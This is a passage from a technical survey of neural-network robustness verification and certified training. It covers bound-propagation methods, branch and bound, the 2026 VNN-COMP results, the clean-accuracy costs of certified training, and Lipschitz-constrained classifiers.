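Its true minimum is again 0.5. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are $(x_1+x_2)/2+1$ and $(x_1-x_2)/2+1$. Their sum, $x_1+2$, can reach 3, so the bound is −0.5. No other convex description of the separate units gives a tighter bound. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, both ReLU inputs are 1, and the smallest convex region containing a ReLU's graph on $[-2,2]$ includes the point with input 1 and output 1.5. Any such description therefore allows both units to output 1.5 at once, which again gives a sum of 3.

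For ℓ∞ balls, α-CROWN comes close to the best that methods treating each unit separately can do. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Salman and colleagues (2019). Getting tighter bounds requires considering units jointly or dividing the problem into cases.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation considers units jointly by reasoning about products of their values. In the one-input example, write $u=\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $v=\text{ReLU}(-x)$. One of them is always zero, so $uv=0$, and $u-v=x$. Hence

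$$(u+v)^2 = u^2+v^2 = x^2 \le 1,$$

which gives $u+v\le1$ and a margin of at least 0.5.

A computer can't efficiently solve equations such as $uv=0$ for thousands of units. The relaxation instead replaces $u^2$ and $v^2$ with new variables $U$ and $V$ and requires the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&u&v\\u&U&0\\v&0&V\end{pmatrix}$$

to be positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^\top Ma$ is never negative for any vector $a$, where $M$ is the matrix. This condition is weaker than the original equations but still implies $(u+v)^2\le U+V$, and so yields the same bound.

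The method also succeeds on the two-input example, where linear bounds fail. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies $y^2=yz$. Let $s$ be the sum of the two outputs and $d$ their difference. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

$$(s-x_1)^2+(d-x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2\le2.$$

So $s$ is at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, and the margin is at least 0.08. This lower bound is well below the true minimum of 0.5 but is enough for a proof.

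The drawback is that the matrix links every unit to every other, and the time needed to solve the problem grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 units, even with the best solvers and hardware.

### Complete methods

Interval, linear and semidefinite bounds are incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true statement however long they run. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. In the worst case, that time grows exponentially with the size of the network, as Maleki and Adibi (2026) note in *Cascading Robustness Verification*.

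A constraint solver searches for a counterexample and tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that one exists. In the one-input example, the solver checks whether any $x$ in the range satisfies $1.5-u-v\le0$. If $x\ge0$, then $u=x$ and $v=0$, so $x$ would have to be at least 1.5, which is outside the range. The case $x<0$ fails in the same way, so no counterexample exists. Modern solvers such as NeuralSAT also record the conflict behind each contradiction, so they can skip other combinations of cases that contain it.

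Mixed-integer programming gives each uncertain ReLU a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. For $u=\text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the constraints are

$$u\ge0,\quad u\ge x,\quad u\le b,\quad u\le x+1-b.$$

Setting $b=1$ forces $u=x$, and $b=0$ forces $u=0$. If $b$ can also be fractional, adding the last two constraints gives $2u\le x+1$, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. General-purpose solvers use such relaxations to rule out many combinations of $b$ without trying each one, but they become slow on large networks.

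Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines a fast incomplete method with splitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the algorithm:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this problem is finished.
2. Otherwise choose a ReLU unit and split the problem in two, one part with the unit on and the other with it off.
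3. Treat both parts in the same way. The original proof is complete when every part has a positive bound.

Even interval bounds succeed on the one-input example once it is split at $x=0$. For $x\ge0$, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second is exactly 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. The other half is symmetric. In the two-input example, linear bounds succeed after two splits. The first split is on the sign of $x_1+x_2$. If $x_1+x_2<0$, the first unit is off and the bound rises to 0.5. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, the bound remains −0.5, and a second split on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ raises it to 0.5 in both parts.

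The method is complete because a network with $n$ units becomes linear after at most $n$ splits along any path. It is practical when most parts need far fewer splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN for the bounds and adds a multiplier β for each split, which includes the condition "this unit is on" or "this unit is off" in the linear bound. It processes many parts at once on a graphics processor, adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of units, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

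Ren and colleagues reduce the number of bounds to compute. They found that in the search trees of α,β-CROWN, the bound rarely falls from one split to the next. More than 97% of the paths had no fall at all for four of the five networks they studied, and 72% had none for the fifth. Their program therefore makes several splits at once and, if the bound is then positive, searches back for the split where it became positive. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

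The two examples compare the methods as follows. The true minimum is 0.5 in both.

| Method | Bound, one input | Bound, two inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 | about two runs of the network |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.5 | backward passes for every layer |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.5 | at least 0.08 | roughly cubic in the number of units |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 0.5 | exponential in the worst case |

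### From verdicts to certified accuracy

To measure certified accuracy, researchers run a verifier on every test image that the network labels correctly. Many verifiers try an attack first, because a successful attack disproves robustness for that image with little computation. Each image is either proved robust, refuted by a counterexample, or left unresolved because the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose.

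Counting the unresolved images along with the proved ones gives the highest robust accuracy that the results allow. If an attack fails on all the unresolved images, its attacked accuracy equals this upper bound, which exceeds the certified accuracy by the fraction of images left unresolved.

Konstantin Kaulen measured the gap for six convolutional networks that he trained to be easy to verify and contributed to the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

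| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
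| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network could still be more robust, because certified accuracy partly depends on how easy a network is to verify. Finding out which is more robust would take much more computation, since the 2,994 timeouts already account for about 35 days of running time.

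A different verifier can also certify some of the remaining images, because one valid proof is enough. Maleki and Adibi ran a linear-programming verifier on MNIST images and passed those it couldn't certify to a semidefinite one. The linear verifier alone certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite one alone 22%, and the two in sequence 36%. The sequence took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone. Since 36% is the sum of the two separate results, the verifiers seem to have certified almost entirely different images. In theory the semidefinite verifier should have certified nearly everything the linear one did, but it often failed to converge. At most 48% of the images could be robust, so up to 12% may have been robust but uncertified.

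### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, 13 programs competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Many of the problems involve aircraft controllers, power grids or databases instead of image classifiers.

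Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won by solving 94% of the problems, with 1,982 properties proved and 1,182 refuted. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second with 1,947 proved and 1,161 refuted. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, refuted 1,007 properties but proved only 544. Simple attacks therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need more advanced methods.

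The results of α,β-CROWN on five image benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
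| Kaulen's six networks | not stated | 360 s on average | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no trouble with the largest network, but in some of those problems the adversary could change only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller and the perturbation radius is only 1/255, yet 77 problems remained unresolved. Transformers multiply internal values together and pass them through functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

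These shares are not certified accuracies, because the people who submitted the benchmarks chose the problems for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. Kaulen deliberately included problems that had timed out after 1,000 seconds.

Progress is easier to see on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The first verification runs took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

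The competition also exposed mistakes in the verifiers. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, but none from Vibecheck or third-placed PyRAT. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample or the right answer is known in advance. On the transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, but images with known attacks had already been removed, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

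### Tighter bounds under ℓ2

Linear bounds are much less effective against ℓ2 perturbations. α-CROWN draws its lines using a separate range for each unit, so it in effect encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

Suppose that 100 inputs lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around zero, and a verifier has to bound the sum of their ReLUs from above. The true maximum is 10, which occurs when every input is 0.1. The linear method bounds each ReLU from above by the line $(x_i+1)/2$. The constant terms add up to 50 and the remaining terms add up to at most 5, so the bound is 55.

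Chiu and colleagues designed SDP-CROWN to correct this. It keeps the slopes from α-CROWN but uses a semidefinite relaxation of the ball to compute a better constant. Here the constant drops from 50 to 5, so the bound is exactly 10. A full semidefinite method needs about $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ units. SDP-CROWN adds only one variable per layer and can otherwise run like α-CROWN.

SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of the images, at 73 seconds each, on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 units. A network of this size is far too large for the older semidefinite methods. Linear bounds alone verified 2.5% of the images, and adding branch and bound raised this to no more than 6%, at up to 289 seconds per image.

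That network's training had kept its Lipschitz constant small. SDP-CROWN does much worse without such training, because its enclosures can be much too large. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix turns it into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the axes. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the individual units. If the first ellipsoid is long, thin and tilted, the second contains a lot of empty space.

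*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposed keeping the tilted ellipsoid as an additional constraint. Doing this exactly would require a large semidefinite condition at every step. The method instead uses a stricter condition that takes less computation, based on diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The method also rescales the rows and columns to make this test easier to pass, and it optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

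The table gives verified accuracy for four of the 14 networks. The Lipschitz column shows the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is a crude upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 5.1 | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
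| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 0.99 | 7.5% | 49% | 51.5% | 54% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |

On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method's verified accuracy was 2 to 11.5 points higher than that of SDP-CROWN, which had come fairly close to the upper limit on most of them. On the other five, it was 17 to 57.5 points higher than that of the best earlier verifier, and 27 to 63.5 points higher with branch and bound, which was limited to 150 seconds per image. CNN-A and CNN-A-Adv have the same architecture, with about 215,000 parameters, so the difference in how easy they are to verify comes from their training.

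These results are limited in scope. The method handles only ReLU networks, and the largest radius for CIFAR-10 is 32/255, or about 0.125, a quarter of the customary ℓ2 radius. For CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% of the images have neither a proof nor a successful attack. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, so they probably come from samples of 200 images. If so, sampling error alone could shift a figure near 50% by several points.

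### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one network, one input, one norm and one radius. A proof at the customary ℓ2 radius doesn't cover the customary ℓ∞ ball, or vice versa. For example, on CIFAR-10, a proof at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

Most proofs also concern the network as exact arithmetic would compute it, whereas real computers round their results.

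Certified accuracy on a test set is proven for those images but is only a statistical estimate for new ones. If the test set contains 10,000 images drawn at random from the same distribution as the new ones, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The existing proofs don't cover any particular new image, so certifying one requires running the verifier again, which can take minutes. Without the true label, the verifier can prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball.

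## How much clean accuracy is lost by training networks to be easy to verify?

On CIFAR-10, networks trained to be easy to verify have clean accuracy about 7 to 10 points lower than adversarially trained networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and about 23 to 25 points lower at 8/255. But a verifier can certify them on about 65% of test images at the smaller radius and about 36% at the larger one, compared with almost none for adversarially trained networks.

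### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a branch-and-bound verifier on adversarially trained networks for up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at those radii, the networks still classified 73.26% and 41.62% of the full test set correctly, so many of the uncertified images may well be robust.

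Branch and bound has to split the problem on ReLU units that can be either on or off within the ball, and adversarially trained networks have many of these. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under the same conditions, estimated the share of such units by sampling points around MNIST digits. A network trained with EDAC, a strong variant of adversarial training, had about three times as many as a network trained on interval bounds.

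The radius matters too. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of the images for an adversarially trained network.

### Training on interval bounds

Adversarial training searches the ball for a high loss and minimises what it finds. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. Let $\underline m_j$ be the interval lower bound on the correct class's lead over class $j$. The interval loss is

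$$L_{\text{int}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L \;\le\; L_{\text{int}}.$$

A step of interval training takes only about twice as long as an ordinary one. The perturbation radius has to grow gradually from zero, and in CTBench this takes up half of the training at 2/255.

The tiny network from the previous section shows how a loose bound can cost clean accuracy. Let its margin be

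$$m(x) = b - w\,\text{ReLU}(x) - w\,\text{ReLU}(-x),$$

and let the ball run from −1 to 1 around an input at 0. The true minimum is $b-w$, but the interval bound is $b-2w$. The predicted class changes at $|x| = b/w$. Robustness at 0 requires this boundary to lie beyond 1, while an interval proof requires it to lie beyond 2. An input of another class at 1.8 would then get the wrong label, with no need for it as far as robustness at 0 is concerned.

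Different units would avoid the loss. Intervals are exact for $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x-1)$ because both are off throughout the ball. Earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues found that interval training switches units off to gain precision. This can leave the network with less usable capacity, but the number of inactive units doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.1, some newer methods switch off more units than plain interval training and are still more accurate.

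### Mixing attacks with bounds

SABR, from 2023, computes interval bounds over only a small part of the ball. It first runs an attack to find a high-loss point, then uses a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ near that point, keeping the box inside the ball. In the example above with $\lambda = 0.1$, an attack would move the input to 1, and the box would run from 0.8 to 1. One unit is off throughout this box, so the interval bound is $b-w$, the true minimum.

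The SABR loss is not a valid bound for the whole ball, because the worst point may lie outside the small box. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the full ball after training.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{int}}.$$

Raising the weight $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but lowers its clean accuracy. At 2/255 in CTBench, pure interval training ($\alpha = 1$) gives 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.01$ gives 78.82% and 64.41%. Pure adversarial training ($\alpha = 0$) gives 88.67% clean accuracy, but the verifier failed to certify any of the ten images tried. Some other settings differ between these networks, but Mao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the weight within one method. Reducing the weight from a high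 value improves both accuracies at first. Below some point, clean accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy falls sharply.

The best weight depends on the radius. At 8/255, the tuned $\alpha$ is 0.5 instead of 0.01, and SABR's $\lambda$ is 0.7 instead of 0.1.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher here is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, makes the student's internal features resemble the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares their output probabilities instead:

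$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{int}}.$$

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $x'$ is an attacked version of $x$. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

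The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

| Training method | Results from | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | 91.27% | – | – | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial | De Palma | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
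| Intervals only | Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | *Adversarial Distillation* | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

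The CC-Dist figures are averages of six runs and the others come from single runs. The attacks, verifiers and time limits also differ somewhat between papers.

Distillation, which trains the network to imitate a teacher, recovers a little clean accuracy. The method underlying CC-Dist reaches 79.83% at 2/255 and 54.13% at 8/255 without distillation, and adding it raises these figures by 1.8 and 1.1 points.

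At 2/255, AD-CERT is 0.65 points ahead of De Palma's figures for CC-Dist in certified accuracy and 2.4 points behind in clean accuracy. The AD-CERT paper reports a larger lead in certified accuracy, 5.4 points, from a comparison under identical conditions. But its rerun of CC-Dist used settings chosen for AD-CERT and certified 59.80% of the images, 4.6 points below De Palma's average.

The loss is much smaller on easier tasks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and 98.53% certified accuracy.

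### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Reporting a single pair of accuracies for each method can be misleading, because each method has settings that trade one accuracy for the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore tried 300 configurations per method on each benchmark. They kept each configuration unless another was at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

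At 2/255, SABR was best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. Better tuning raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy at this radius by more than 1 point each over earlier published results. At 8/255, the methods' curves lay close together, and even plain interval training was among the best where clean accuracy was high. Newer methods have therefore brought little progress at the larger radius. Plain interval training did better when it kept some weight on the clean loss, which later work had dropped.

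Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set, as is usual in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose settings instead, every curve was worse. Published accuracies are therefore somewhat too high, although training on fewer images may account for part of the drop.

### Three sources of lost accuracy

The CTBench networks allow a rough division of the loss in clean accuracy:

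| Change of training method | Clean accuracy lost, 2/255 | Clean accuracy lost, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial | 2.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Adversarial to MTL-IBP | 9.9 points | 24.4 points |
| MTL-IBP to intervals only | 11.3 points | 5.8 points |

The first row approximates the clean accuracy lost to robustness itself. The losses in the other two rows come mostly from regularisation, the constraints that training places on the network to tighten the bounds. MTL-IBP constrains the network enough for branch and bound to succeed, while pure interval training constrains it further, until interval bounds alone are nearly enough to verify it.

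Loose bounds also have a direct effect, leaving some robust images without a proof. At 2/255, intervals alone certify 54.22% of the images on the interval-trained network, and a complete verifier raises this only to 55.99%. On the MTL-IBP network, intervals certify 0.62% and the complete verifier 64.41%. The interval bounds on the MTL-IBP network are thus loose, and the verifier tightens them by splitting. Since 67.69% of the images survive attack on this network, at most 3.3% are robust but unproved.

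Loose verification bounds lower clean accuracy indirectly, because the network has to be regularised to tighten them. With an exact bound, this regularisation would be unnecessary, and the only loss of clean accuracy would come from making the network robust.

At 8/255, the extra loss of clean accuracy doesn't make the networks more robust. The certified networks in the table are about 36% accurate under attack, compared with 41.62% for De Palma's adversarially trained network. Mao and colleagues found certified and adversarial training about equal, but their adversarially trained network scored 35.93% under attack after 240 passes through the data, while a version trained for 30 passes in the AD-CERT paper scored 42.55%.

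Some kinds of proof don't require losing this much clean accuracy. SortNet, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack of any interval-trained network in the table. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

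Training on tighter relaxations has often given worse results than training on intervals, although one would expect a tighter bound to reduce the need for regularisation and so produce a better network. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses intervals for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. At 8/255 in CTBench, it has about the same clean accuracy as interval training but certifies 32.59% of the images instead of 35.28%. However, it certifies about 1 point more than interval training at 2/255 and 2 points more on TinyImageNet.

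According to Mao and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues (2022) attributed the paradox to discontinuity and sensitivity in the training loss. A single ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to $u$ illustrates the discontinuity. CROWN usually bounds it from below by a line of slope 1 if $u$ is greater than 1, and slope 0 otherwise. At $u = 0.99$ the lower bound on the output is 0, and at $u = 1.01$ it is −1. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, which the gradient does not reflect. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

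Sensitivity means that the bound can change sharply and irregularly as the weights change. The slopes of the linear bounds depend on the ranges of earlier units, which depend on earlier weights, so a training step that should improve the bound may make it worse.

Balauca and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this work but still consider interval bounds the most effective for training. SABR and MTL-IBP instead keep the interval bounds and reduce their influence.

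### What intervals cannot prove

Better training can't remove all the imprecision of interval analysis. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some true statement about those points.

Interval analysis can overestimate the score of even a small network. Suppose a network with one input and one hidden layer has a score of 1 at $x=-1$, −1 at $x=0$ and 1 again at $x=1$. Each hidden unit contributes a term that either never falls or never rises as $x$ increases. The score drops by 2 between −1 and 0, so the falling terms must drop by at least 2 in total. Over $[-1,1]$, interval analysis maximizes each term separately, taking rising terms at $x=1$ and falling terms at $x=-1$. All the terms sum to 1 at $x=1$, and taking the falling ones at $x=-1$ instead adds at least 2, so the upper bound is at least $1+2=3$,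 even if the score never exceeds 1.

Interval bounds on the score of a network of this kind lose precision wherever the score falls and then rises within the perturbation ball, regardless of the weights. Interval training therefore favours scores that change direction as little as possible there, which limits the functions the network can learn.

### Variation between training seeds

Training runs that differ only in their random seed give different networks, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, then tried to verify each on the same 100 images. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the share of images verified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation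 of 28.9 points. For networks that detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, this standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

The MNIST differences weren't due to the choice of images. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, and the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. For the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Each proof was limited to five minutes, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were.

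Le and Cao conclude that the improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest being 9.85 points, are probably unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification vary much less. In CTBench, the standard deviation of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three seeds was between 0.09 and 0.68 points for every method.

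Even this smaller variation makes many comparisons inconclusive. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of interval training, SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist all lie between 35.05% and 35.41%, too close to rank. AD-CERT's lead there is somewhat better supported, with a three-seed average of 35.78% against 35.23% for MTL-IBP and standard deviations below 0.2. At 2/255, its lead of 0.67 points over MTL-IBP comes from single runs and could be due to the seed, but the 8.4-point gap between MTL-IBP and plain interval training is far too large for that.

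## Can a classifier be built so that each prediction carries its own guarantee?

Two kinds of classifier can provide a guarantee with each prediction, mainly against ℓ2 perturbations. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so the winning class's lead in a single run gives a radius within which the prediction can't change. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input, and the winning class's share of the votes gives the radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these two methods as the current state of the art under ℓ2. Smoothing has much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, but each certificate takes thousands of runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

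### From a margin to a radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, and suppose its Lipschitz constant under ℓ2 is at most 1. An adversary who moves the input by $\varepsilon$ can then move the score vector by at most $\varepsilon$. The most harmful way to use that movement is to lower the correct class's score by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. The margin therefore falls by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, and the prediction stays the same at every distance below

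$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2}.$$

For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the certified radius of a prediction is $\text{margin}/(L\sqrt2)$. The usual radius for 1-Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or about 0.141, so certifying it requires a margin of about 0.20.

A large margin does not show that a prediction is robust if $L$ is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this work, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.24.

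### Limiting every layer

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the constant is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length, so the true constant is 0.1. The radius certified from the product is then a tenth of what it could be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they and their products preserve the length of every vector.

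Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- **In the loss.** Training adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$, which is zero for orthogonal matrices. The weights end up only close to orthogonal.
- **In the layer.** Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns it into an allowed $W$. One choice is the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is a rotation whose angle training can choose freely.
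- **In the optimiser.** Each training step moves $W$ along the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Each step multiplies the weights by the exponential of a small matrix, and a few terms of the exponential's series approximate it well. The approximation errors add up, so the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

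LipNeXt also has to combine information from different parts of an image. The attention layers of transformers multiply parts of the input by one another, and like the function $x^2$, they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Convolutions can be used instead, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and does nothing else, except perhaps change its sign. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

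A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself rule out high accuracy. When classes are separated, Yang and colleagues' classifier, which compares distances, is accurate and robust with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some constrained architectures can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

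### Trading clean accuracy for margin

An ordinary network can enlarge its margins by multiplying all its scores by ten, but that also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten. A network with a fixed constant has to earn its margins by separating the images, so the loss has to reward margin explicitly. A common loss subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score before computing the usual penalty. With two classes and a lead $M$ for the correct one, it is

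$$t\,\log\big(1+e^{-(M-m)/t}\big).$$

A typical offset is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ for a target radius $\varepsilon$. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly training keeps trying to increase the margin on images that already meet the target.

The slope of the loss determines how much each image influences the weights. With $m = 0.2$ and $t = 0.05$, an image that the network gets right with a lead of 0.3 has 12% as much influence as one it gets wrong with a lead of −0.5, so training concentrates on fixing the mistake. At $t = 1$, the correct image has 71% as much influence, and much of the training goes into widening a lead that is already sufficient for the target. This helps at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, as Brau and colleagues report of high temperatures in practice.

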